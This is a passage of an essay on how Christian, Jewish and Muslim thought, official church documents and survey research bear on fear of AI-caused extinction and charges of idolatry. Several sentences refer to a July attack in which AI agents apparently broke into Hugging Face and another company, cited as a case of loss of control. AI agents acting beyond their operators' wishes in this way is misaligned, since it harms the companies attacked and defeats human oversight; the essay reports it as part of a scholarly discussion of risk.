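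Kaufman's suspicion of the afterlife has a secular counterpart. Torres (2015), writing for IEET, a technology think tank, argued that for religious people "there is no such thing as human extinction", because souls outlive bodies and God will remake the world. Christians do believe something like this, but they also believe that a murdered person's soul survives, and they have never thought that this makes murder unimportant. They also have an extra reason for care, since they believe that anyone who destroyed humanity would have to answer for it at the last judgment.

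### Riedener's argument from Aquinas

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021) argues that Christians have a strict duty to reduce the risk of extinction. He starts from the theology of Thomas Aquinas, an influential thirteenth-century Catholic thinker, and asks what would be wrong with humanity destroying itself, apart from the killing involved.

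Part of his answer comes from natural law. Aquinas thought we can learn what God wants of us from our natural inclinations. Like everything else, we tend to preserve ourselves. Like other animals, we have young and raise them. As rational creatures, we want to know the truth about God. Individuals may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to reproduce. If we wiped ourselves out, we would collectively and permanently fail in this duty and in every other part of our earthly purpose, because all of it requires us to exist.

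Riedener also thinks that extinction would show enormous pride. For Aquinas, pride is the worst sin and consists in reaching for what belongs to God, such as decisions about life and death. If a technology we couldn't control killed us all, we would have overrated our mastery of it and thereby settled the fate of every later generation. This is close to the two-sided charge, but Riedener accuses the people who gamble with the species, not those who fear the gamble, of putting themselves in God's place.

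His remaining argument is about what would be lost in a world without humans. Aquinas thought that humans are the only creatures with bodies who can know God, and so the only ones who bear God's image. A utilitarian sees only a difference of degree between a world of flourishing people and a world with one lizard enjoying the sun. For Aquinas, a world without us would lack a whole kind of goodness that God had put there.

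Riedener also considers the objection that God won't let us die out. He replies that Christians who trust in providence still check their brakes and stop at red lights, and that if all the misery we know of is compatible with God's care, extinction may be as well. He adds that Revelation seems to predict that humans will exterminate each other, since it describes a war just before the earth vanishes. This is his weakest point, because fire from heaven destroys the armies in that chapter, and Bauckham and Baker both insist that the destruction of the world in the Bible is God's work. But his reply requires only that God has not clearly promised to prevent our extinction.

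Another objection is that nobody building dangerous technology intends to kill everyone. Aquinas thought we may sometimes cause a harm we foresee but don't intend, as when we kill an attacker in self-defence. Riedener replies that a professor who speeds through a crosswalk to be on time for a faculty meeting doesn't intend to kill anyone either. Aquinas holds people guilty of a kind of homicide if they kill through lack of "due care", and accepts a foreseen harm only if it is necessary and in proportion to the good. We would give up little of the good that AI promises by doing safety research, so Riedener concludes that we have to do it.

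Christians might also say that they owe more to a wounded stranger at the roadside than to people who may live a million years from now. Riedener accepts that charity can favour those who are near. But he argues that avoiding extinction, like not killing, is a matter of not doing harm, and that an act that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as one that will kill someone next month.

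To make the utilitarian case, Riedener imagines that humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time, each living for 100 years. That makes 100 million billion future lives. Raising the chance of this future, rather than extinction, by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a billion lives for certain.

These two ways of reasoning recommend much the same research and treaties, but they differ in some cases. If killing an innocent scientist would lower the risk, a utilitarian presumably ought to do it, whereas a follower of Aquinas may not kill, lie or steal even to save the species. A utilitarian can also weigh the risk of extinction against poverty and spend the money wherever it does more good, but Riedener says that Christians can't make up for endangering humanity by being generous elsewhere.

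A guarantee of survival would weaken the utilitarian case far more than it would weaken ordinary concern. If God will preserve humanity, nearly all of the 100 million billion lives may be safe already. The essay *Christians and effective altruism* therefore predicts that Christians who care about the distant future will give less attention to extinction and more to things like research and saving money for later causes. But the eight billion people now alive would still be in danger. Lowering by one percentage point the chance of the disaster that leaves 800,000 survivors would save about 80 million lives on average. Riedener's argument about pride would also still hold, because people who gamble with eight billion lives are making God's decision for him whether or not he rescues a remnant.

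Riedener's argument has two gaps when applied to AI. He deliberately sets aside cases in which another intelligence replaces us, which include some of the AI scenarios people fear most. His points about natural law and pride seem to apply to those cases anyway. But his point about God's image applies only if a superintelligence would not bear that image, and he leaves open whether a more perfect form of reason might make the universe more valuable.

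The other gap is who has the duty. Riedener asks what humanity as a whole ought to do, and compares it to a driver, but most churchgoers neither build AI nor regulate it. The duty not to endanger others falls plainly on the companies that build AI and the governments that let them. For an ordinary congregation, giving money to safety research looks more like charity, which Riedener agrees can favour those who are near. His appeal to Aquinas is also somewhat ironic, since Aquinas, as Wyg notes, considered a universe without human beings an impossible supposition.

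### Trust and effort in Judaism and Islam

Jewish writers discuss this problem in terms of *bitachon*, trust in God, and *hishtadlut*, the effort a person has to make. The Book of Deuteronomy tells anyone who builds a house to put a parapet round the roof so that nobody falls off. The Talmud warns people not to stand in a dangerous place and count on a miracle. Bahya ibn Paquda, who wrote a classic account of trust in eleventh-century Spain, thought that trusting God did not permit anyone to drink poison. Rabbis disagree about how much effort is enough, mostly in discussions of earning a living. The twentieth-century rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, known as the Chazon Ish, held that trust means believing that nothing happens by chance and that everything comes from God. He called it an old mistake to think that trust means being sure that things will turn out well. On that account, a person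 can trust God completely without knowing whether AI will end in disaster.

In the best-known saying about *tawakkul*, the Muslim term for trust in God, a man asks the Prophet Muhammad whether he should tie up his camel and trust in God, or leave it loose and trust in God. Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust. The ninth-century scholar al-Tirmidhi collected this version, and scholars have questioned its chain of witnesses, but Muslims tell a similar story about the caliph Umar, who turned back from Syria in the seventh century because of a plague. When one of his commanders asked whether he was running away from God's decree, Umar answered that they were running from God's decree to God's decree, meaning that God had decreed the means of escape as well as the plague. The camel's owner can follow Muhammad's advice only if he has a rope. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence,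 the equivalent of tying the camel may be to wait before building one.

### A Catholic "AI doomer"

A year before he made fun of Hinton's plan for a motherly AI, Scott Hurd accepted the label "AI doomer" in a two-part essay for EarthBeat (2024), the environmental section of National Catholic Reporter. Hurd says he expects disaster at every turn. On some days he nearly agrees with people in Silicon Valley who call the threat from AI total, but he isn't sure that a person of faith can go that far.

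So Hurd's faith limits the fear, as defenders of providence think it should, but it doesn't lead Hurd to ignore the danger. Hurd takes comfort from *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 letter on the environment, largely because Francis takes disaster seriously. He warns against meeting predictions of doom with "irony or disdain", and quotes his predecessor, Benedict XVI, on the Church's task of protecting humanity from self-destruction. In *Hope for an AI doomer*, the second part of the essay, Hurd calls Francis a kindred spirit. Hurd finds hope in the letter that people who stand together can resist powerful companies and change course, but doesn't predict that God will step in if they fail.

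By 2024, Hurd was also worried that people would treat AI as a god. The two-sided charge makes the doomer a kind of idolater, but a doomer like Hurd can evidently fear both what AI may do and the worship of AI.

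## What official religious documents say about idolatry and catastrophe

Hurd speaks only for himself. Official documents are better evidence of what religious institutions will stand behind, because a committee, and sometimes a pope, has to agree on the wording. The documents most relevant to idolatry and catastrophe come from the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, and from the Vatican. Both object to people putting religious hope in AI, but they differ on fear. Southern Baptist leaders have told Christians not to be afraid, because God is in control, while Vatican officials have written that the danger deserves serious attention.

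### Southern Baptists and the command not to fear

In April 2019, the convention's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released a statement of principles on AI at an event in Washington. According to the ERLC's *Nine months later*, no Protestant group had issued such a statement before. Christianity Today (2019) reported that about 65 evangelicals initially endorsed it, including the convention's president, J. D. Greear. The statement has twelve articles, each pairing an affirmation with a denial. The ERLC later reprinted the full text in *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide for churches.

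In Article 2, the signers deny that AI is worthy of "man's hope, worship, or love", and they cite the commandment to have no other gods. Other articles reject specific hopes. Article 4 denies that anyone but Christ can ultimately do away with death and disease, which rules out the hope that AI will make people immortal. Article 7 warns against using AI as a reason to move towards lives of pure leisure, even if society becomes rich enough to allow it. Article 12 denies that AI will satisfy our longing for a perfect world.

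Luther's explanation of the same commandment begins with fear, which the signers leave out of their list. They mention fear elsewhere, for a different reason. In the preamble, they write that Christians "must not fear the future or any technological development" because God is sovereign over history and nothing will supplant his image in human beings. In Article 12, they say they do not fear what is to come because God knows everything and nothing people create can thwart his plan of redemption or replace humanity as his image bearers.

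This argument rests on providence. In the signers' account, frightened Christians have too little confidence in God, which is different from revering a machine too much. Someone who considers both fear and hope idolatrous could answer that distrust of God and reverence for a machine go together, and could cite Isaiah 42:8, a verse listed under Article 12 in which God refuses to share his praise with idols. But the article also denies that AI will ever usurp God as the creator of life, and the verse fits that denial at least as well. The passage in 2 Timothy that Safahi quoted seven years later is a more obvious reference for fear.

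The ban on fear is also much broader than the reasons for it. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic that killed a billion people, the signers could still say that God's plan was on course and that nothing had replaced humanity as his image bearers. Taken literally, "any technological development" would include the hydrogen bomb, which many sensible Christians have feared.

According to the complacency objection, people who forbid fear will neglect precautions. The signers did not, at least on paper. They asked for continual human oversight of bias, and for human oversight or review of any lethal action that AI substantially enables. They wanted the public, not just developers and governments, to have a say in AI policy, and they said that no AI, however advanced, should receive the authority to govern. They also predicted that AI would "far surpass many human abilities", a fairly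 bold forecast in 2019. But they never considered what would happen if such an AI stopped doing what its users wanted. Nearly all the dangers they listed come from people who design AI badly or use it for bad ends.

The whole Southern Baptist Convention took up AI in June 2023, about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. In *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, the delegates said they wanted to approach AI with "eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". They turned down both responses but called neither idolatrous. Their wording also doesn't count against the campaigner, who may want to test AI models rather than reject them. The delegates themselves warned of "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes" and asked governments and companies to regulate and develop the technology with the utmost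 care.

The delegates quoted the 2019 statement twice, once from its preamble and once from Article 12. Each time, they left out a nearby sentence about not being afraid. That may be a coincidence, since resolutions have to be short, but the omissions make the later text milder.

The resolution ends with a line from the denomination's confession of faith, that God will bring the world to its end "in His own time and in His own way". This leaves God's way of ending the world open, so it doesn't quite promise that AI won't end the world first, though the quietist could take it that way. The delegates added that no technology can usurp God's power, which places AI below God but implies very little about its power over us.

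The ERLC's guide for churches repeats that no technology can rival God's control. It then works through cases a pastor might meet, including a lonely teenager who has grown attached to a chatbot and discusses self-harm with it. The guide recommends direct and immediate intervention, shared access to the teenager's devices, and professional help as needed. It thus affirms that God controls even the most advanced AI systems and still calls for quick action when people can see a danger. If Southern Baptists have done little about the risk of extinction, it may be more likely that they don't think the risk is real, or haven't thought about it, than that their theology forbids them to worry.

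AI was not on the agenda when the Southern Baptist Convention met in June 2026. The convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) contains eleven texts, on subjects from assisted suicide to part-time pastors. The closest to AI says that watching church online does not by itself count as attending, and the only idolatry the texts condemn is political. Religion News Service's *Southern Baptists oppose amnesty, political violence, women pastors at annual meeting* (2026) explains that these resolutions express the sentiment of the meeting and are not binding. The delegates met a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so their silence on AI is weak evidence of what they would say now.

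### Extinction and idolatry in *Antiqua et Nova*

Two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, issued *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025 with the approval of Pope Francis. This long note about how AI differs from human intelligence discusses both human extinction and idolatry.

Antiqua et Nova discusses extinction in its section on war. Paragraph 101 says that it is a small step from machines that can kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. Some researchers therefore see an existential risk, because AI might act in ways that threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself". The document says this danger "demands serious attention" and connects it with the Church's long-standing worry about weapons whose destructive power nobody can control.

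The passage groups catastrophic and existential risk together, since it includes the loss of a region, which would leave most of humanity alive. It also attributes both to weapons, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had only computers. But near the start of the note, the dicasteries write that AI can find solutions its programmers did not foresee, and that this raises questions about human safety. This is close to what safety researchers mean by misalignment, although the note doesn't develop the idea.

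In the next paragraph, the dicasteries call the risks from AI itself "theoretical" and say the more pressing worry is that people with bad intentions will misuse it. They argue that nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, but history's many atrocities show what people do with power. This ranking was reasonable in January 2025. It may still be right, although there has since been one real case of danger from AI itself, the July attack, in which nobody died. But the dicasteries compare only how near the dangers are, and don't address whether the more distant one could be worse.

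The dicasteries turn to idolatry almost immediately afterwards, under a new heading. They write that some scientists and futurists are optimistic about AGI, and that as society loses touch with God, some people are tempted to look to AI for meaning or fulfilment. They call it idolatry to put a human artifact in God's place. They say AI may be even more seductive than the mute idols of the Psalms, but that people made it, trained it on human writing, and keep it running with their labour. They conclude that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, which then becomes enslaved to its own work.

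That conclusion fits the hopeful well, since expecting engineers to abolish death takes great faith in human ability. But the fearful usually complain that engineers don't understand what they are building, and someone who thinks humanity is about to lose control of its own invention is hardly treating humanity as a god. A defender of the charge could point out that the same paragraph mentions people who treat AI as an "Other" greater than themselves, and the fearful do think AI may become greater than us in some ways. But the dicasteries mean an "Other" with whom people want to share their existence and responsibilities, and safety researchers are trying to prevent or at least limit that kind of sharing.

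The note's three paragraphs on catastrophe come directly before three on idolatry, and the dicasteries don't use either set to play down the other. They don't call the fear of extinction idolatrous. Nor do they argue, as Wilson comes close to doing, that false worship matters so much that other dangers can wait. The note therefore disproves the strongest form of the complacency objection, that nobody can condemn AI idols without making light of the danger. But it isn't evidence of what happens in a parish where the priest, with only ten minutes for a sermon, preaches on paragraph 105 and never mentions paragraph 101.

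### The Theological Commission on hope and despair

The International Theological Commission advises the Vatican on doctrine, but its advice does not bind the pope. In March 2026, with Leo XIV's permission, it published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, a study of what it means to be human when some people hope to redesign the species. National Catholic Reporter highlighted its warning that people who put total trust in technology, in a world ruled by machines, risk exchanging the living God for a "virtual God".

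The commission's most useful passage for the two-sided charge is paragraph 13, though it doesn't mention idols. The theologians write that human beings know they are finite and can respond in four ways. They can make their limits absolute, as if nothing lay beyond them; escape into a "fictitious infinity"; try to come to terms with being finite; or live with the tension between the finite and the infinite and hope for fulfilment as a gift. The commission adds that despair, examined closely, is also a way of getting rid of this tension, either by running from our limits or by making them absolute.

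The immortalist seems to be escaping into a fictitious infinity. The despairer, certain of doom, has made human limits absolute. On this account, both have replaced a difficult uncertainty with a conclusion. The account therefore links hope and fear, which Elrod's essay did not, and like Tillich's definition of idolatry, it applies even if neither person thinks AI is all-powerful. It doesn't apply to the campaigner, who thinks the outcome is open and is trying to change it. The commission was writing about human limits in general, so applying the passage to forecasts about AI goes beyond what the theologians said.

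They are also fairly sympathetic to fear. They write that today's challenges to our idea of the human can arouse fears "which are often not unfounded", and that many people feel humanity's future is at risk and needs everyone's urgent help.

Catholic Outlook's *Almost a Blasphemy* (2026), an essay reprinted from the magazine Commonweal, attributes a harder view to the commission. According to the essay, the theologians think it is a mistake either to welcome or to fear the day when machines make humanity obsolete, because the idea itself is an intellectual error. The danger they see is that people might come to believe that machines can or should replace us. This view is close to the charge that both hope and fear about AI can be idolatrous, since it treats enthusiasts and alarmists as sharing a false premise.

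Christians have good reason to reject the claim that humans could become obsolete, if "obsolete" means "no longer worth anything", because they believe that each person has infinite dignity, whatever machines can do. But most people who fear extinction are afraid that humans will die, not that they will lose their value, and dignity doesn't prevent death. A mistake about what people are worth can also cause deaths, if it leads companies to risk people's lives. This is presumably compatible with the essay, which allows that the futures the theologians dread might be inevitable and says the Church may have to defend humanity even then.

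### Benanti on superintelligence

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and moral philosopher who advises the Vatican on AI, has gone further than any of these documents. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he argues that nobody may build systems that people can't control, and that work on superintelligence must not go ahead without sufficient oversight, a broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and clear public consent. He also wants binding treaties and independent bodies to enforce them. The essay is an opinion piece in Transformer, a publication about AI, so despite its title it represents only Benanti's views.

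Benanti comes near the idea of idolatry, though he doesn't use the word, when he warns of "the inadvertent erection of a new, lifeless authority". *Antiqua et Nova* quotes a verse from the Book of Wisdom saying that what an idol maker produces is dead, and so is worth less than the person who worships it. Benanti similarly objects that people would be placing themselves under something that has no life or conscience. For him this is a reason for more precaution. If it is wrong to let a made thing rule us, then we ought to make sure that it can't, and that requires testing, oversight and the willingness to stop. His warning encourages this kind of care, probably because he aims it at the people who would hand over control and not at those who worry about losing it. The complacency objection assumes that talk of idols has the opposite effect.

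A commenter on the essay worried that readers would take Benanti's claim that an algorithm can't possess the breath of life to mean that AI can never be creative enough to be dangerous. The worry is reasonable, because even if humans have souls and machines don't, we don't know exactly which abilities need a soul. Benanti doesn't draw that conclusion himself. He assumes that an uncontrollable system is possible, and he uses the difference between humans and machines to argue about who should be in charge.

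### What the encyclical leaves out

Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on May 15, 2026. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from the pope and carries far more authority than a note from two departments. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers and industrial capitalism. In paragraph 137 of the new letter, Leo XIV warns against both demonising tools and idolising them.

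Leo's objection to treating AI as a god or as a devil is a little different from the charge that ascribing godlike power to it is idolatrous, whether in fear or in hope. Since a devil isn't a god, he can say that both attitudes are wrong without saying that both are idolatry, which makes his position easier to defend.

Safety researchers would recognise some of the letter. In paragraph 98, Leo admits that even the designers of AI have only a limited understanding of how it works. He writes that developers create a framework in which the intelligence "grows", rather than designing every detail, and that what happens inside it remains unknown. This is a large part of why researchers fear misalignment, since it is hard to be sure of a system's goals without understanding how it works. Leo also warns that anything said about AI may soon be out of date.

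He discusses alignment by name in paragraph 107. He argues that giving AI human values isn't enough if a few people choose which ones, because those who control the systems will then impose their moral vision on everyone. He wants politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions.

The paragraph assumes, however, that those who control AI can make it do what they want, which safety researchers doubt. When the July agents broke into another company, they were not carrying out the moral vision of OpenAI's management. Leo's worry and the researchers' worry can both be right, but they call for different solutions. If every community had its say and a large majority voted to build superintelligence as fast as possible, that would answer Leo's complaint about a powerful few, but the system could still be misaligned.

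The encyclical disappointed several writers on AI risk. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) complains that it reads at times like a 2022 paper on AI ethics, with its attention to biased algorithms, water use and data sovereignty. The article argues that the retraining Leo offers people who lose their jobs would be useless if AI companies automate as much work as they intend. Its more serious objection is that he never discusses AGI or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists believe it poses. It compares him unfavourably with both *Antiqua et Nova* and Benanti.

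In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about the risk of extinction, praises the letter's passages on slowing down and on how little anyone understands these systems. He hopes the Church will join a broad alliance against reckless AI companies. But he calls it "bizarre" that such a wide-ranging letter doesn't discuss a misaligned superintelligence, and thinks the omission suggests to readers that the risk is too remote to bother with.

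A commenter under the Transformer article defended the pope, arguing that nobody knows whether AI progress will keep accelerating or level off, and that a warning many people find exaggerated could do more harm than good. That was a fair point about the Church's credibility, but progress since May has made levelling off seem less likely, and the July attack has made loss of control seem less far-fetched.

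The best defence is that Leo asked for much of what the critics want without relying on their forecast. A government with the power to slow AI down can use it for any reason, and a Catholic who thinks extinction is science fiction may still support giving it that power to protect workers or democracy. A campaigner might well prefer such an ally to one who accepts the forecast and does nothing. *Antiqua et Nova* also remains in force, and Leo didn't withdraw its paragraph on existential risk. But how far to slow down, and what to check in the meantime, depends on what one is afraid of. A pause for public consultation could end before anyone knew whether the systems were safe.

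### Whether the idolatry critique explains the omission

Häggström thinks Leo left out extinction because of the view in paragraph 99, where Leo denies that AI has the kind of intelligence that people have. Leo writes that AI imitates some functions of human intelligence but has no body, feels nothing and doesn't understand what it produces. Häggström suspects that someone who believes this will find it easy to assume that AI could never threaten humanity's position, though he adds that Leo at least has a coherent reason for the belief, since Leo thinks that people have immortal souls. Leo's critics don't attribute the omission to a belief that the real problem with AI is that people idolise it. If that were the reason, the encyclical would be the most important example of the harm the complacency objection predicts.

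We can test both explanations by comparing documents. If either belief were enough to make a document omit extinction, other documents that express the same belief should omit it too.

| Text | False worship or authority | Machine minds | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERLC, 2019 statement | AI is unworthy of hope, worship or love | AI can't be a moral agent | Not discussed |
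| Southern Baptist Convention, 2023 | No technology can usurp God's power | Only humans are moral agents | Dangerous outcomes, in general terms |
| *Antiqua et Nova* | Putting AI in God's place is idolatry | AI can't think | Existential risk "demands serious attention" |
| Benanti | AI must not become a "lifeless authority" | AI has no breath of life | Uncontrollable systems are unacceptable |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Warns against idolising tools | AI doesn't understand what it produces | Missing, according to its critics |

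Neither explanation fits the evidence well. *Antiqua et Nova* has a longer and harsher passage on idolatry than anything Leo's critics quote from the encyclical, and it explicitly denies that AI can think. A footnote adds that even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent would still only be performing functions. Yet the document takes existential risk seriously. Benanti also denies that machines have anything like a soul, and he makes the strictest demands of all. There are only five texts, and different people wrote them, so a belief that did not stop the dicasteries from taking the risk seriously might still have stopped Leo. But the passages his critics quote give no sign that he considered the danger and dismissed it as idolatrous.

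Häggström's explanation has another problem. In paragraph 99, Leo also grants that AI often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computing capacity. A system could cause death without understanding it, so a reader could accept the whole paragraph and still worry about extinction. Some readers will probably find the paragraph reassuring anyway, and Häggström is right to be concerned about them.

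A more likely explanation is the kind of letter Leo was writing. He took his name from the pope who wrote *Rerum Novarum* and signed his own encyclical on its anniversary. The tradition that began with that letter is about who owns things, who works, who decides and who gets left out. Biased algorithms, lost jobs and a few companies' control over AI fit that tradition easily, but extinction fits less well because it would happen to owners and workers alike.

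Leo may also have followed *Antiqua et Nova* in ranking human misuse as the more pressing danger, and so used his limited space to write about misuse and left the other danger to an earlier document. That would be a judgment about evidence and priorities, which someone could dispute by pointing to the July attack. Arguing from evidence is harder with people who have learned that their fear is a sin.

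Catholics can accept both texts. A bishop preaching about AI could take the warning about existential risk from paragraph 101 of the note and the call for a politics that can slow things down from paragraph 107 of the encyclical. Together they come fairly close to Benanti's position, and the bishop could add paragraph 105, on idolatry, without contradicting either.

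## What surveys and experiments show about faith and concern

The complacency objection concerns sermons that warn about idols without also covering extinction. No published study seems to have tested whether such sermons make believers less careful. Researchers have tested a related question, whether people who think God controls the future worry less about disasters. Their best evidence is about the climate and gives the objection some support. The evidence about AI is thinner and does not show that believers are calmer than anyone else.

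### Worry about AI among believers

Most American Christians are probably worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026), 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25 percent were not. Roughly 60 of every 100 American adults are Christians. Even if all 27 who were unconcerned or gave no answer were Christians, the other 33 Christians, or 55 percent, would be concerned, and the real figure is probably much higher. We can't infer much about weekly churchgoers this way, because there are few enough of them that most could be among the unconcerned.

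Surveys of churchgoers usually ask about dangers other than ascribing godlike power to AI. Lifeway Research's *American Churchgoers Sept 2025 AI Report* (2026) found that 61 percent of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. According to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*, the figure was 67 percent for those with evangelical beliefs and 55 percent for the rest. Barna, an American firm that studies religious life, found that 65 percent of practising Christians and 79 percent of pastors were concerned about AI beginning to act as a replacement for God. Even more were worried about it misinterpreting scripture.

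Many Christians already worry about something like idolatry. But a person can fear that AI will draw people away from church without having an opinion on whether it will kill anyone. The worry also doesn't stop people from relying on AI. Christianity Daily's *Half of practicing Christians trust AI for spiritual growth* reports that practising Christians in Barna's survey of 1,514 adults generally trusted AI more than pastors or non-practising Christians did.

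*God or the Machine?* (2026) addresses the question more directly. Its first study measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and its second asked 411 religious Americans how much of a threat they considered AI. In both countries, more religious people had more negative attitudes toward AI. The researchers examined possible reasons for this in the American sample, including the belief that God made humans in his image and an aversion to "playing God". Riedener's case against risking extinction draws on both ideas. Faith may give people reasons to distrust the builders of AI as well as reasons to stay calm.

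This is the best evidence against the idea that believers are complacent about AI, but it has limits. Someone can score high on AI anxiety because of jobs or privacy. An average can also hide a smaller group of very calm believers, the ones the objection is about. Fel and Kozak (2025) compared emotions towards AI and got a somewhat different result: the Christians in their study had moderate feelings, slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers had the most intense and varied ones.

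Politics makes all such comparisons hard to interpret. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned. Regular churchgoers in the United States are more conservative than other people, so they may now seem less worried about extinction because of their politics rather than their faith.

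A simplified example shows how large a gap politics alone could create between churchgoers and other people. Suppose that 70 percent of churchgoers are conservatives and 30 percent are liberals, that the proportions are reversed among everyone else, and that faith has no effect. With YouGov's latest figures, 49 percent of churchgoers would be worried, compared with 56 percent of the others. A columnist could easily cite that seven-point gap as proof that religion makes people complacent. With the 2023 figures, the share who are worried would be about one point higher among churchgoers than among the others.

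Liberals and conservatives seem to differ much more over extinction than over AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 52 percent were more concerned than excited, while 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The blog post *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (prorevnews, 2026) reproduces Pew's figures for the same question a year earlier, when 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

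A survey can also mislead about cause and effect. In one of the experiments in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people read about advances either in AI or in other sciences, and those who read about AI became less religious in their convictions, at least for a while. If that happens outside the laboratory, someone who reads a lot about AI might become both more worried and less devout. A survey would then find more worry among less religious people, and it would look as if faith kept the others calm.

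### Thinking about God and taking a machine's advice

Experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning the message each person receives. The best-known experiments on God and AI are in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023), which reports eight experiments with a total of 2,462 people.

*Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes experiments in which researchers prompted about half of the participants to think about God, then compared how willing each group was to take advice from AI. In one study, people wrote about what God meant to them. In another, patients in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either religious or secular music. The advice covered subjects such as films, mutual funds, dental treatment and romantic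 partners.

People who had been thinking about God were more open to the machine's advice. Karataş and Cutright argue that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so a human adviser loses some of their advantage. Most people still preferred the human, but Cutright said the balance moved closer to 50/50 in many situations. The researchers also found a matching pattern in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and their use of robo-advisers, programs that manage investments.

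If the finding held up, it would be awkward for preachers who, like Safahi, want people to keep their own judgment, because a sermon on how small and foolish we are might make listeners more willing to follow AI recommendations. That willingness wouldn't show that they had begun to worship AI. Karataş and Cutright tested whether people accepted AI because it seemed mysterious in the way God does, and found no support for that.

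But the finding has not held up well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five original online experiments. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four. Even a correlation of 0.03 means that the reminder of God accounted for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in how much people relied on AI. Overall, the effect was not statistically different from zero.

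Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, so the dental clinic result has not had the same test. In *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), the original researchers, Karataş and Cutright, responded, as its full title indicates, that the effect may depend on whether participants follow the instruction and on what they already thought of AI. They could be right, since people paid to write a few sentences about God online may not think about God very hard. But they proposed this explanation after a failed replication, and it needs a new experiment to support it. For now, the best estimate of the online reminders' effect is close to zero.

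A Japanese preprint, *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, supports the first step of the explanation. In two studies with 168 and 120 people, writing about God made participants feel smaller. Whether feeling small then makes people trust machines is disputed.

These experiments measure whether people take advice from AI, so they don't directly test the complacency objection, which is about whether people take precautions. A person might follow an AI system's film recommendation and still want the government to test the next model. Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*, propose that religion may make people both warier of chatbots and more open to moral advice from AI. That would help explain why believers seem suspicious of AI in some studies and trusting in others.

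### Divine control and the climate

Climate change is the closest comparison that researchers have studied in depth. Human activity causes it, scientists have warned about it for decades, and some believers answer that God is in charge.

Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, reasoned that because cutting emissions costs money now and does most of its good later, people who expect history to end fairly soon should value that good less and be less willing to pay for it. In their survey of Americans, people who believed in the Second Coming were less likely to support policies against global warming. When they held a range of demographic and cultural factors constant, the belief lowered the probability of strong support for government action by 12 percent. The effect was larger when they stopped adjusting for party, ideology and distrust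 of the media, so politics accounted for some of the raw difference.

The evangelical writer Carter (2013) called it absurd to conclude that people who expect Jesus to return don't care about later generations. The study doesn't quite show that they don't care, since a person can care about their grandchildren and still oppose a carbon tax. Its measure is also weak, because Christians who believe that Jesus will return "someday," as Carter puts it, don't necessarily expect it soon, and only those who do have a shorter future to plan for. Barker and Bearce report that 76 percent of the Republicans in their sample professed the belief (quoted in Dolan 2013), which makes it a poor way to identify people who think the world is about to end.

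The result may not apply to AI even if the reasoning is right. A believer who expects Christ within fifty years has little to gain from preventing floods in 2100. But Hubinger was warning about the next ten years and Amodei about the next twelve months, and almost nobody expects the Second Coming soon enough to make those dates irrelevant. If anything, people who expect it soon should care more about AI than about the climate.

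The strongest evidence for the complacency objection is more recent. John Kane and Samuel Perry studied the belief that God, rather than humanity, controls what becomes of the earth. Their paper, *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, begins with a national survey of more than 5,300 people, who said how far they agreed that "God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth." The more they agreed, the less likely they were to consider climate change a major crisis, to think that humans cause it, or to support policies against it. This held after Kane and Perry adjusted for religion, politics and other characteristics.

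The researchers recognised that this might be only a correlation, so they also ran an experiment with 3,333 people, registering the plan in advance. They varied what participants heard about whether God or humanity controls the earth's climate. People who heard that God controls it thought climate change was less severe. NYU's *John Kane on the Link Between Religious Beliefs and Climate Change Attitudes* (2024) calls this a causal link, which seems fair because the messages were assigned at random.

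The statement in the survey is very close to what the quietist believes about AI, and close to the reason Southern Baptist leaders gave in 2019 for not fearing any technology. A preacher who tells a congregation that God won't let machines destroy us should therefore expect some of them to worry less, at least briefly. A survey experiment can't show how long the change lasts or whether people do anything differently. This experiment also tested a message about God's control, not one about idols.

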